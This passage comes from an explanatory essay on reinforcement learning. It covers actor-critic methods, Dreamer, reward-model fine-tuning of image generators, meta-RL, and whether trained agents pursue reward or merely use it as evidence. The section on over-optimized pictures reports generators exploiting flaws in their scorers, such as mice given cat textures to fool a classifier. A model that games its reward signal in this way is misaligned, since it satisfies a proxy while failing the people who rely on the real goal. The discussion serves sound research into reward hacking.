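$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=f_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s).$$

For a single weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, with one action, this is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\, \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial z_j}.$$

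The last two factors resemble those in the REINFORCE formula, with the action itself in place of its log-probability. But the return $G$ doesn't appear, so reward affects the policy only through the critic. The update strengthens whatever would shift the action towards a higher predicted return. If the critic's curve is flat at the speed of the policy's current throw, the policy doesn't change, even if the throw earns a return of 100.

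Each part of an action gets its own slope. Suppose the robot also chooses how loudly to whistle as it throws. REINFORCE would multiply the gradients for speed and loudness by the same return, so a lucky throw would also credit the loudness that happened to accompany it. A critic that has learned that whistling makes no difference removes this chance credit by giving loudness a slope of zero. But if loud whistles went with careful throws in the critic's data, the critic may predict more return for louder whistling, and training will then make the robot whistle louder.

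The critic's predictions about untried actions shape the policy even when they are wrong. Suppose throws faster than 1.5 hit a lamp and return −10, but the critic was trained only on throws up to 1. In the example, the policy passes 1.5 on its fifth step. A robot that keeps practicing would then hit the lamp and the critic would adjust, but a policy trained on a fixed log would keep increasing the speed to 2.

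So although the actual reward for an untried throw still can't affect the weights, the critic's guess about it can.

### From DDPG to soft actor-critic

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that with continuous actions, greedy selection would require maximizing over the whole range of actions at every step. Dividing the range into a few settings doesn't help much, since a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has 10 million combinations. The *deterministic policy gradient* avoids this search by training a policy to output an action, using the critic's gradient to shift that action toward a higher estimated value.

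*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), which combines this with DQN's stored transitions and target networks. Both the actor and the critic have a target network. To train the actor, the program takes only the state from storage. The current actor supplies the action, and the critic supplies the slope at that action, so DDPG can learn from old experience without importance ratios. The actor always outputs the same action in the same state, so the program adds random noise to its actions while collecting data.

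The actor in DDPG is roughly a learned shortcut to the greedy action, so DDPG has Q-learning's problem with overestimates. An actor that climbs the critic's slope tends to end up where the critic is too high, and the critic's own targets then contain that inflated value. *Twin delayed DDPG* (TD3) makes three changes to limit the damage:

- It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. If they predict 3.0 and 0.4 for an action that neither has much data on, the target uses 0.4.
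- It adds a little random noise to the next action when it computes the target, which flattens narrow peaks that the actor could otherwise climb.
- It updates the actor less often than the critics, usually half as often, so that errors in the critics have time to shrink.

*Soft actor-critic* (SAC) also takes the lower of two estimates, but its policy is random. The program draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and the policy turns it into an action, such as $a = \tanh(m + \sigma\varepsilon)$. Once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the action is a differentiable function of $m$ and $\sigma$, so SAC can use the critic's slope to adjust both. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness. In the throwing example without the tanh, spreading the throws lowers the predicted return by $\sigma^2$, so with a bonus of $0.02 \log \sigma$ the best standard deviation would be 0.1. The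 policy that maximizes return plus bonus therefore throws at 2 on average, but its predicted return is slightly lower than if it always threw at 2.

*Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025), a paper on how DDPG reuses its stored experience, describes the critic's output as the agent's objective function. This is accurate about how the program trains the actor, but it doesn't describe what the trained actor is trying to achieve.

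### Dreamer

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) extended the slope method from single actions to whole sequences of actions. Its agent, Dreamer, first learns a *world model* from recorded experience. One part of the model compresses camera images and past actions into a short list of numbers called the model state. Another part predicts the next model state after an action, and a third predicts the reward.

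Dreamer then trains its policy on imagined trajectories. Each starts from a state in the agent's past experience and runs for a fixed number of steps inside the model. A critic estimates the value beyond the last step. Every part of this calculation is a neural network, so the program can trace the slope of the predicted return back through rewards, states and actions to the policy's weights. For example, suppose the model predicts that turning the robot 1 degree further left would bring its gripper 2 centimeters closer to a wrapper three steps later, and each centimeter raises the predicted return by 0.05. The slope of the predicted return is then 0.1 per degree of turn. DDPG and SAC would need a critic whose estimates already reflected this consequence, because they take the slope of a single predicted value and don't trace it through the transitions.

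Dreamer averaged 823 on 20 control tasks with camera images after 5 million steps of experience. D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet, which uses a similar world model to plan each action while it acts, averaged 332 after 5 million steps.

A real gripper either touches the wrapper or doesn't, so the true return can jump where a gradient-based method needs it to change smoothly. *PWM*, which presents a method for training policies on many tasks, uses this problem to argue for learned models. It reports that a well-regularized world model can be smoother than the real dynamics, which makes its gradients more useful. The policy therefore follows the gradients of a deliberately smoothed approximation of the world.

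Later versions of Dreamer changed the policy update. DreamerV2 used REINFORCE for Atari games, which have discrete actions, and kept backpropagating through the learned model for continuous control. The final version of DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE for both. It still trains the policy in imagination, but it multiplies the log-probability gradient of each imagined action by an advantage computed from predicted rewards and values. The policy can therefore still learn from actions the agent never took in the real world, if the model predicts that they would have led to reward.

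### Image generators and their scorers

The same technique works when a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's ratings, replaces the critic. Image generators suit this technique because their output is continuous. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, typically for 50 steps, until an image appears. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that human preferences are not differentiable. The reward model is, so the program can compute how the predicted rating would change with each pixel and pass this back through the generator to update its weights.

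In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and called the method DRaFT. They trained a small adapter and kept the original weights frozen. When the reward was a network's rating of an image's beauty from 1 to 10, DRaFT improved scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which is essentially REINFORCE for diffusion models. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4.

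They also varied how many of the 50 steps the gradient passes back through. The table gives scores on HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. ReFL, an earlier method, stops at a random late step and scores a rough prediction of the finished image. DRaFT-LV passes the gradient through only the last step but averages it over several noisy copies of the image.

| Training | HPSv2 score |
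|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT through all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT through the last 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT through the last step | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| DRaFT-LV with different prompts | 0.3349 |
| DRaFT-LV with a different reward model, PickScore | 0.2870 |

Oddly, the more complete gradient does worse. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grow very large when they pass through many steps, and that the gradient from the last step is almost perpendicular to the one from more than 30 steps. Credit computed for the last step also changed the earlier ones, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. When the team switched on the adapter only for the end of the process, it had to run for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images much.

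### Over-optimized pictures

The last two rows of the table roughly indicate how much of the improvement is specific to the scorer. Training on different prompts kept 78% of the gain in HPSv2 score, but training on PickScore produced only 21% of it. Two reward models can reasonably rank images differently, so not all of the missing 79% is error. Still, the gap suggests that a rise in the score used for training overstates how much the images improve.

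Clark and colleagues measured this more directly by training on HPSv2 and tracking PickScore. They also describe models with high rewards whose images looked worse. Shrinking the adapter's weights after training, which moves the model partway back to the original, balanced the two scores better than stopping early or penalizing distance from the original model.

Some of the failures are easy to see. A generator trained to make images hard to compress drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Other generators drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In a deliberate test, Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals kept their mouse shapes and took on catlike textures. The classifier relies heavily on texture, so following its gradient changed the animals' texture without making them cats.

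Reward training also improved the images in ways people would recognize. The model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time before training, and almost always after training on a mixture of reward models.

After long enough training on the beauty score, the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Clark and colleagues attribute such collapses to flaws in the reward models. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) instead attributes them to maximizing expected reward itself. This seems right about the loss of variety. If one image scores 7.1 and another 7.0, a generator gets the highest average by always producing the first, even if both scores are perfectly accurate. This also explains why randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units didn't help, since that only creates a new score to maximize.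 A better reward would help with the octopus, however.

Sampling methods can also exploit a scorer's errors, but only after they produce an image that benefits from one, whereas a gradient can point towards an error before any such image exists. Newer methods add another source of error. LaSRO (2025), for example, trains a second network to imitate a non-differentiable reward, then follows that network's gradient.

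### What remains at run time

A separate critic such as DDPG's plays no part after training, and neither does the reward model used to train an image generator. DOODL, another method that Clark and colleagues tested, instead leaves the generator's weights unchanged and uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the starting noise for each new image. It made generation about 60 times slower, and it can't work without the reward model. An agent that plans with a reward model as it acts also needs that model after training.

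The slopes also carry little information about reward. If we add 100 to every return that the critic predicts, the slopes and the actor's updates stay the same. An actor trained on $-(a-2)^2$ and one trained on $100 - (a-2)^2$ would end up with identical weights if they started with identical weights and saw the same states. Both can learn to output 2 in this situation without representing how much return a throw will bring.

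The policy may still represent reward internally. A policy that has to find the best speed for cans at many distances may well compute something like the predicted miss. In Dreamer, a probe would probably find reward information that the policy can easily access, because the policy's input is the model state, which the program trains to predict rewards as well as images. This would not show that the policy uses the information, and the same is true of a policy that shares a trunk with its critic.

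### A proposed bet about cheese

In 2023, Turner and a critic of his views debated whether Dreamer would produce something closer to a reward maximizer. They discussed a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse reached it in about 69% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner.

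The critic argued that Dreamer's developers had worked much harder on building a strong maximizer, so a mouse trained with DreamerV3 should do better. He gave it a 50% chance of finding the cheese more than 90% of the time and a 20% chance of finding it more than 99% of the time. Turner expected it to learn faster but would have been somewhat surprised by a result above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He added that the case would be substantially different if Dreamer planned with its world model while acting. The critic replied that Dreamer doesn't search while acting, although its policy does read the world model's state.

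The mouse's moves are discrete, so DreamerV3 would train it with REINFORCE. This would differ from ordinary policy-gradient training mainly in using imagined experience. The reward model used in that imagined experience would have learned from the same mazes, where the cheese was always near the corner, so it could partly confuse the cheese with the corner, as the original mouse did.

Even if the mouse always found the cheese, that wouldn't show whether the policy cares about reward, because cheese was the only source of reward in both training and testing. It would show that the policy had learned to pursue cheese rather than the corner, which Turner could accept without changing his view of reward. A contributor to the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the type of algorithm doesn't determine whether a policy optimizes reward either. Model-free training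 may produce a policy that does, and model-based training may produce one that doesn't, depending on details such as the environment and the amount of data.

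## Agents that receive reward as an input

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains networks to use their past rewards, which they receive as an input. A network trains on many related tasks, such as bandits with different payouts, and has a memory that can hold its past actions and their rewards. After training, engineers freeze the weights, and the network adapts to each new task through its activations alone.

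### Slow learning and fast learning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which passes a list of activations called the *hidden state* from each step to the next. At every step, the network also receives the environment's current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It plays several episodes of one task before moving to another. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes.

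An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective makes early exploration worthwhile, because the agent can use what it finds in later episodes. Duan and colleagues tested this with random mazes in which the target stayed in the same place for two episodes. The agent's successful runs averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

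They also trained the network on bandits in which each arm had its own randomly chosen probability of giving a reward of 1. The table compares the network's total reward with that of random choice and that of the Gittins index, a strategy that is optimal for a discounted version of the problem.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
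| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, the network performed worse than the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a similar network with an actor-critic algorithm. During training, each reward went both to the network as an input and to the program that updated the weights. During testing, the weights were frozen, so reward could affect the agent only as an input. Agents trained without that input performed no better than chance on the bandit tasks.

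### How an update connects reward to action

A single unit can show how a policy gradient makes a network respond to observed reward. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and the program picks the better arm at random before each run. Each run has two pulls, and the first is random. The unit then receives $x = 1$ if the first pull gave a reward and $x = -1$ if it didn't, and it pulls the same arm again with probability $\sigma(wx)$. The weight $w$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1.

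Suppose the first pull gives no reward, the unit happens to change arms, and the second pull gives a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of changing is $-\sigma(wx)\,x = 0.5$, so $w$ rises by 0.05. It rises by the same amount if the first pull gives a reward of 1 and the unit repeats that arm and gets another 1. Changing arms after a reward, or repeating an arm after no reward, lowers $w$ by 0.05 when the second pull is rewarded, but only 18% of these choices are rewarded, compared with 82% of the others. At first, $w$ therefore rises by an average of 0.016 per run. When $w$ reaches 3, the unit repeats a rewarded arm and abandons an unrewarded one 95% of the time.

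The update strengthens the connection from observed reward to action because responding to reward raised the return, just as it strengthened the one-unit robot's connection from trash to grabbing because responding to trash raised the return. That robot couldn't develop a connection from reward because reward wasn't among its inputs. Learning to respond to reward also depends on variety in the tasks. If the left arm were good in every run, a network could earn 90% by always choosing it and ignoring the rewards from earlier pulls.

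### Two arms that may have been swapped

In the online debate about Turner's essay, one critic used an example and credited it to Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist who worked on *Learning to reinforcement learn*. In the example, REINFORCE trains two networks, one with no inputs and one with a memory of its rewards. Both learn to pull the left arm. Engineers then freeze the weights and swap the arms.

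We can work out what the second network should do. Suppose the good arm pays 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the left arm has been the good one. There is a 1% chance that someone has just swapped them, and no other swap can happen. The odds of a swap therefore start at 1 to 99, or about 0.01. A bad arm fails nine times as often as a good one, so each failure on the left multiplies the odds by 9, and each success divides them by 9.

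| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Expected reward from the left arm | Expected reward from the right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 7.36 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The best policy keeps pulling the left arm after two failures and switches to the right arm after the third. Trying the right arm sooner would give no extra information, because exactly one arm is good and a pull of either arm gives equally strong evidence about which one it is.

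After a swap, the network with no inputs keeps pulling the left arm forever, much as the frozen Q-learner kept returning to the corridor where the reward used to be. Over the next 100 pulls, it would collect about 10 rewards, while the best policy with a memory would collect about 87. A network with a memory can learn this policy if its training includes swaps, and can then follow it with frozen weights.

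### A learned algorithm inside the policy

The critic objects that a plain policy gradient can produce a network whose own learned procedure pursues reward. REINFORCE doesn't plan or model its environment, but the network it trains may do both. The critic compares this to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. On this view, Turner's argument fails even though he limits it to policy-gradient methods.

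An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the claim that the algorithm a trained agent uses can differ from the one that trained it. Their agent chose between two actions. The first led to room A 75% of the time and otherwise to room B, while the second did the reverse. One room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which room was better varied between episodes. Suppose the agent takes the second action, reaches room A, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner would repeat the second action because a reward followed it. An agent that uses a model would switch to the first action because it leads to room A more often. The trained agent followed the model-based pattern even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations.

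*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with the true probability of each version of the task, updates these probabilities after every observation, and acts to earn as much as possible on average. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like these agents.

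Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the trained and Bayes-optimal agents stored. In a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each arm has given each reward. A separate network could translate the trained agents' hidden states into the optimal agents' states quite accurately. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the trained agents also remembered irrelevant details such as the order of the results. This evidence is weaker than the match in behavior, since even untrained networks' states could look similar to the optimal ones on the bandit tasks.

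These tasks lasted only 20 steps and had known solutions. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a network approximates the Bayes-optimal policy only if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. The shortfall with 50 arms and 500 pulls shows that training doesn't always find that optimum.

The objection defeats any general claim that policy gradients can't produce an agent that tracks reward and changes its plans accordingly, but it doesn't establish that such an agent has reward as its goal. In the example with the swapped arms, a simple counter follows the best policy exactly. It adds 1 whenever the left arm fails or the right arm pays, subtracts 1 in the opposite cases, and chooses the right arm when the total is at least 3. This counter never predicts a reward or compares two options. The critic also notes that a simple rule like this could replace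 the network, so a network that switches arms at the right time may only be counting.

### Reward as evidence or as a goal

An agent may use observed reward as evidence about where to find something else it seeks, or it may seek the reward itself. An agent that seeks reward will also use past rewards as evidence, so showing that an agent uses reward this way doesn't rule out that reward is also its goal.

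In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, reward served as evidence about which arm to pull. The agent had 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identified the best arm. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that the second arm paid 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times. The first pull earned 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from any of the other ten arms. But the whole sequence earned 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the first ten arms one by one until finding the best one.

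A reward of 0.1 from the eleventh arm was just as useful for the agent's next choice as a reward of 1, because each payout indicated which arm to pull. The network received the reward in this task as a label, with a separate input for each possible payout. But the agent used this label to earn more reward later, so the experiment is consistent with both an agent that seeks reward and one that has only learned which arm to pull after each label. The two are hard to tell apart in a bandit because there is nothing to achieve apart from reward.

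The trash robot is a better test. Suppose a room has two cans, one with a hole that lets wrappers fall back onto the floor. The robot can't see the hole, but after each drop a display shows the reward, which is 1 if the wrapper stayed in and 0 if it fell out. After training in many rooms, the robot tries one can and switches to the other if the display shows 0. It could be using the display to find the can that holds trash. It could also be trying to make the display show 1, or to get the reward that the computer records for training.

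These always went together in training, so a test has to pull them apart. Engineers could freeze the weights and offer the robot three options:

| Option | Display shows | Computer records | Wrapper stays in the can |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | No |
| B | 0 | 1 | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A robot that seeks the number on the display should choose A, one that seeks recorded reward should choose B, and one that seeks to get trash into the can should choose C. This test works only if the robot has learned that the display is wrong. Engineers could turn on a red light whenever the display is false, and teach the robot what the light means by training it to predict where wrappers end up and what the computer records. They couldn't teach this by rewarding the right choices when the red light is on, because that would train the preference they wanted to measure. They would also need to check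 the robot's predictions before the test, since a robot that hadn't learned what the light means might choose A because it relied on the display.

Removing the reward input, as Wang and colleagues did, can't replace this test, because an agent that wants trash in the can and an agent that wants reward would both do badly without that input. The first would lose its evidence about the cans, and the second would lose its evidence about what earns reward.

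### Copying the way an algorithm learns

Some networks learn to adapt to reward even though reward never scales their updates or serves as a training target. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded each training run, from the unskilled early attempts to the skilled later ones. They then trained a transformer on these records to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it.

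In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room and could observe only its own position. With frozen weights, the transformer performed poorly at first in a new room but improved over many episodes until it was nearly optimal. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from. To improve this way, it had to see two to four episodes at once, enough to include some of the learning. A transformer trained only on expert runs mostly failed to improve, presumably because those runs contained no learning to copy.

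The transformer had learned more than which actions tend to be rewarded. In a bandit task, the better arms had odd numbers 95% of the time in training and even numbers 95% of the time in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the standard bandit algorithm it had copied, while an agent trained by the RL² method did worse.

Training made every recorded action more probable in its context, including the mistakes, without rewarding the transformer. If Laskin and colleagues had recorded agents that got worse with practice, the transformer would presumably have learned to get worse too. Its improvement is therefore good evidence that it can use reward to choose actions, but not that it pursues reward as a goal, since it may only be predicting what a learning agent would do next.

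In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin contrasts algorithm distillation with the training of an ordinary feedforward network, where the reward comes too late to affect how the network processes its input.

### Asking for a particular return

A *return-conditioned* model takes a future return as an input. Engineers label each step in a log of past runs with the return that followed, then train the model to predict the action from the state and this label. When they use the model, they enter the return they want. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example, and a later version plays many Atari games.

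In the earlier example of hindsight credit assignment, the robot had been careful in 80% of its successful drops and 20% of its failed ones. A model that learns from a log of those drops will therefore be careful 80% of the time when asked for a return of 1 and, with the same weights, 20% of the time when asked for a return of 0. The requested return works as an instruction, which the model follows even when the return is low, whereas a policy that pursued reward would be careful regardless of the requested return.

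Asking for a high return doesn't always produce the policy with the highest average return. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 2, and a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. In the log, every return of 10 came from a gamble. A model asked for 10 will therefore always gamble and receive 1 on average, half as much as the safe action gives.

Laskin and colleagues point out that the Atari model can't improve by trial and error within its context and needs changes to its weights to adapt to a new game. They suggest that the contexts of such models were too short to show any learning.

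### Language models that see their scores

Language models can also receive scores for their earlier answers as text. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that these scores are enough for a model to carry out reinforcement learning without weight updates. After each attempt at a problem, a program adds the answer and its score to the prompt and asks for another answer. It alternates between asking for an answer different from all earlier ones and asking for the best answer the model can give based on the highest-scoring ones.

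Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The model could see its earlier attempts and the rewards for them, which it assigned itself by scoring each step from 0 to 3. Within 50 attempts, it solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when it couldn't see its earlier attempts. It did significantly worse when they left out the scores and asked only for new answers. This comparison also removed the request to build on the best answers, so it can't isolate the effect of the scores, but Song and colleagues report a drop whenever rewards were absent.

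In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, attention to an earlier answer was significantly correlated with that answer's score in 29.1% of the attention heads examined, compared with the 5% expected by chance. These heads may have responded to the scores or to the quality of the writing, which presumably differed between answers with high and low scores.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that attention could do something similar to REINFORCE. If attention gives more weight to earlier answers with higher scores, those answers pull the model's activations more strongly in their direction. The proof constructs a network that does this, but it doesn't show that trained language models do.

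Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by giving models false scores. A small Qwen model did better on two sets of programming problems and a set of simulated science tasks when it could see its earlier attempts. It improved almost as much when they reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared best. Replacing the scores with random ones or removing them also made little difference.

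They then gave six models the same earlier programs with different scores. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, seeing the programs with their true scores did not improve results. In 133, it helped, but random or reversed scores helped at least as much. True scores did better than both in only 14. This count somewhat understates how much scores matter, because it treats ties as cases where the score made no difference, even when every version had reached the highest possible result.

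A more sensitive test measured how often the Qwen model wrote the same program again:

| What the model saw | Repeats of the lowest-scoring program | Repeats of the highest-scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this program's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

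The scores had the effect we would expect from reinforcement learning, but it was small. Showing the model a bad program made it more likely to write that program again, even when that program had a low score. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised its repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger change than any score produced. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate the programs they are shown.

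The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues scored the steps of a Game of 24 answer separately, which can show where the answer went wrong, while a program in the other study got a single score. A model may also be able to tell that a program is bad by reading it, in which case the score adds little. Kwon and colleagues didn't test any very large models.

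The reversed scores resemble the false display in the robot test, but nobody told the models that the scores were false. A model may copy a highly scored program to get a high score, or because it treats the score as evidence that the program works. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that the checker gives high scores to programs that fail. A model that uses scores as evidence should then avoid the highly scored programs, while a model that seeks high scores should keep copying them.

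## Whether a learned value function amounts to valuing reward

A system can learn a value function, which outputs a higher number when it predicts more reward, without valuing reward. In a person, such a number would probably be related to wanting, but in the system it may have no effect on behavior. Even if it affects behavior, the system might want the things that raise the number, such as trash being in the can, rather than the predicted reward.

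### The critic as a training tool

When a robot's actor and critic are separate networks, engineers can delete the critic after training and the robot acts exactly as before. If the critic contained a desire for reward, deleting it should change at least one of the robot's choices. It changes none, so whatever the robot wants must depend on the actor alone. GRPO replaces the critic with the average score of a group of answers, which is clearly not a desire for reward.

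The critic's value estimates can still affect the actor's behavior after the critic is deleted. If the critic overestimated the value of places with blue walls, the actor learned to go there and keeps that tendency. But the actor can have a tendency to approach blue walls without predicting how much reward they will bring.

A robot without a critic could still have goals. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red food pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action.

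Butlin thinks this condition is too weak, because it would also make AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, an agent. He also requires an agent to be capable of *instrumental* behavior, which means producing an output because it helps performance over a whole episode, for example by making a later reward reachable. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas a deep Q-network's move affects what it sees next, and training credits the move for later rewards.

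Butlin's main example learns action values, but his criterion doesn't mention them. REINFORCE also credits each action with later rewards, so a policy that has never had a value function should qualify too. By this criterion, whether a system has goals is a separate question from whether it has a value function. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems which search forward through a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

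### Predictions that make the choice

The deletion argument doesn't work for a Q-network, because removing its predictions leaves no policy. It also doesn't work for a planner that rates possible futures with a learned value function.

Some theories of desire would count these predictions as desires. The philosopher Julia Haas defends one, the *valuational theory*, in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*. On this theory, an organism desires something if processes below the level of awareness assign it a reward or an expected value. The theory therefore covers wanting something as a means as well as for its own sake. Grinding coffee beans, for example, may not be rewarding in itself, but it has expected value because it leads to coffee.

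Haas states the theory for organisms. Applied to a Q-network that predicts 0.9 for heading to the can and 0.5 for wandering off, it implies that the network wants to head for the can more than it wants to wander off. As we expect of desires, these values differ in strength, compete, and change with experience, and the strongest one determines what the network does.

In his 2026 talk, Butlin asked which states of AI systems could play the role of experiences that feel good or bad. He tentatively requires such a state to evaluate something present or imagined, and to feed into further processing instead of causing an action directly. The outputs of a deep Q-network come at the end of the evaluation, so he likens them to feelings of motivation. He considers AlphaGo's value network a better candidate. During play, without any reward signal or learning, it rates possible future positions, and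 its ratings affect the probability of moves that lead to them. Butlin treats consciousness as a further condition, so the comparison with motivation doesn't imply that a Q-network feels anything.

Steven Byrnes has worked out the comparison for planners. He uses "desire" for whatever leads an agent to choose one option over another when it is considering both, such as a desire to get out of debt or to smoke another cigarette. A desire must be part of the agent's machinery, not just a useful description of its behavior. In the planners he considers, a world model predicts each plan's outcome, a learned value function rates that outcome, and the agent follows the plan with the highest rating.

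Byrnes describes such a planner as an agent that starts with no desires and a "demon" that can see the reward signal and edit the agent's desires. The demon represents the update rule. If the agent rates a situation at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the rating. The demon knows nothing about the world, so it uses a crude rule, such as changing the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

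Together, the agent and demon maximize reward, at least roughly. The agent alone pursues whatever the demon's edits have made desirable, which usually isn't reward. So Byrnes accepts that a value function can act as a set of desires, but denies that those desires are generally for reward. *Reward Function Design* likewise notes that actor-critic systems generally use the learned value function, not the true reward function, when making complex plans. This applies to systems that plan with a critic, but a PPO actor doesn't use its critic when choosing actions.

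### People, critics and heroin

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain, proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic. Animal experiments have found that dopamine neurons fire much like a TD error signal. Herd extends this to abstract values. In his account, when a person says they value freedom, their critic has learned to rate their concept of freedom highly.

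He thinks AI developers could use this to set a system's goals more directly than by rewarding its behavior and guessing what it had learned. If a critic governed the system's planning, they could get the system to think about human flourishing and then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic.

The evidence for the human half of the proposal is limited. As Herd says, the most precise measurements come from animals making short, simple predictions, for example that food will arrive three seconds after a light. No one has directly measured how the system handles complicated or abstract choices.

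One commenter objected that his own critic would assign heroin a very high value if he took it, yet he doesn't want heroin. He argued that anyone who separated his reward circuitry from the rest of his brain would miss information about his values that a lifetime of learning had stored in the actor. Herd answered that when a person considers taking heroin, the critic also evaluates the consequences they foresee, such as withdrawal and poverty, and the total is negative.

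Herd's answer works for choices that a person thinks through. He accepts that when people act out of habit, the critic may play no part until the action is over. The disagreement is therefore about how many choices pass through the critic. In a PPO agent none do, so editing the critic after training would not change the agent's choices, and Herd's method of setting goals would need a different design.

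Habits also pose a problem for the claim that a Q-network has desires. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, imagines a man who leaves the refrigerator door open whenever he is hungry, even though he doesn't want it open and is annoyed when the milk goes bad. Haas describes two systems that brain scientists distinguish in people and animals. The habit-based system picks actions by the values they acquired in the past, while the goal-directed system looks ahead with a model. A deep Q-network works like the habit-based system, so its action values may be closer to habit strengths than to desires.

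The case for calling predictions desires is stronger for planners than for Q-networks, though a defender of the valuational theory can reply that expected value is the same whichever system computes it. The systems differ in whether they can act on news, and that matters for wanting. If the man learns that the milk will spoil, he has a reason to close the door at once. A planner could also act on news like this, but a Q-learner can't, as the example with the moved reward showed.

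### Desire as whatever drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, later writing with Nomy Arpaly, ties desire to learning instead of choice. On his *reward theory of desire*, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that it has come about contributes to a signal that drives the organism's learning. Arpaly and Schroeder compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O. People knew what desires do before they knew what desires are, as they once did with water.

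Tan sets out the argument that action and pleasure are only effects of desire. In one experiment, people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that gave them no pleasure and that they rated as worthless. They didn't do this for salt water. So something can apparently be a reward without giving pleasure. To separate desire from action, Tan borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers", imaginary creatures that can't move but feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. They seem to want sunshine, although they can't do anything about it.

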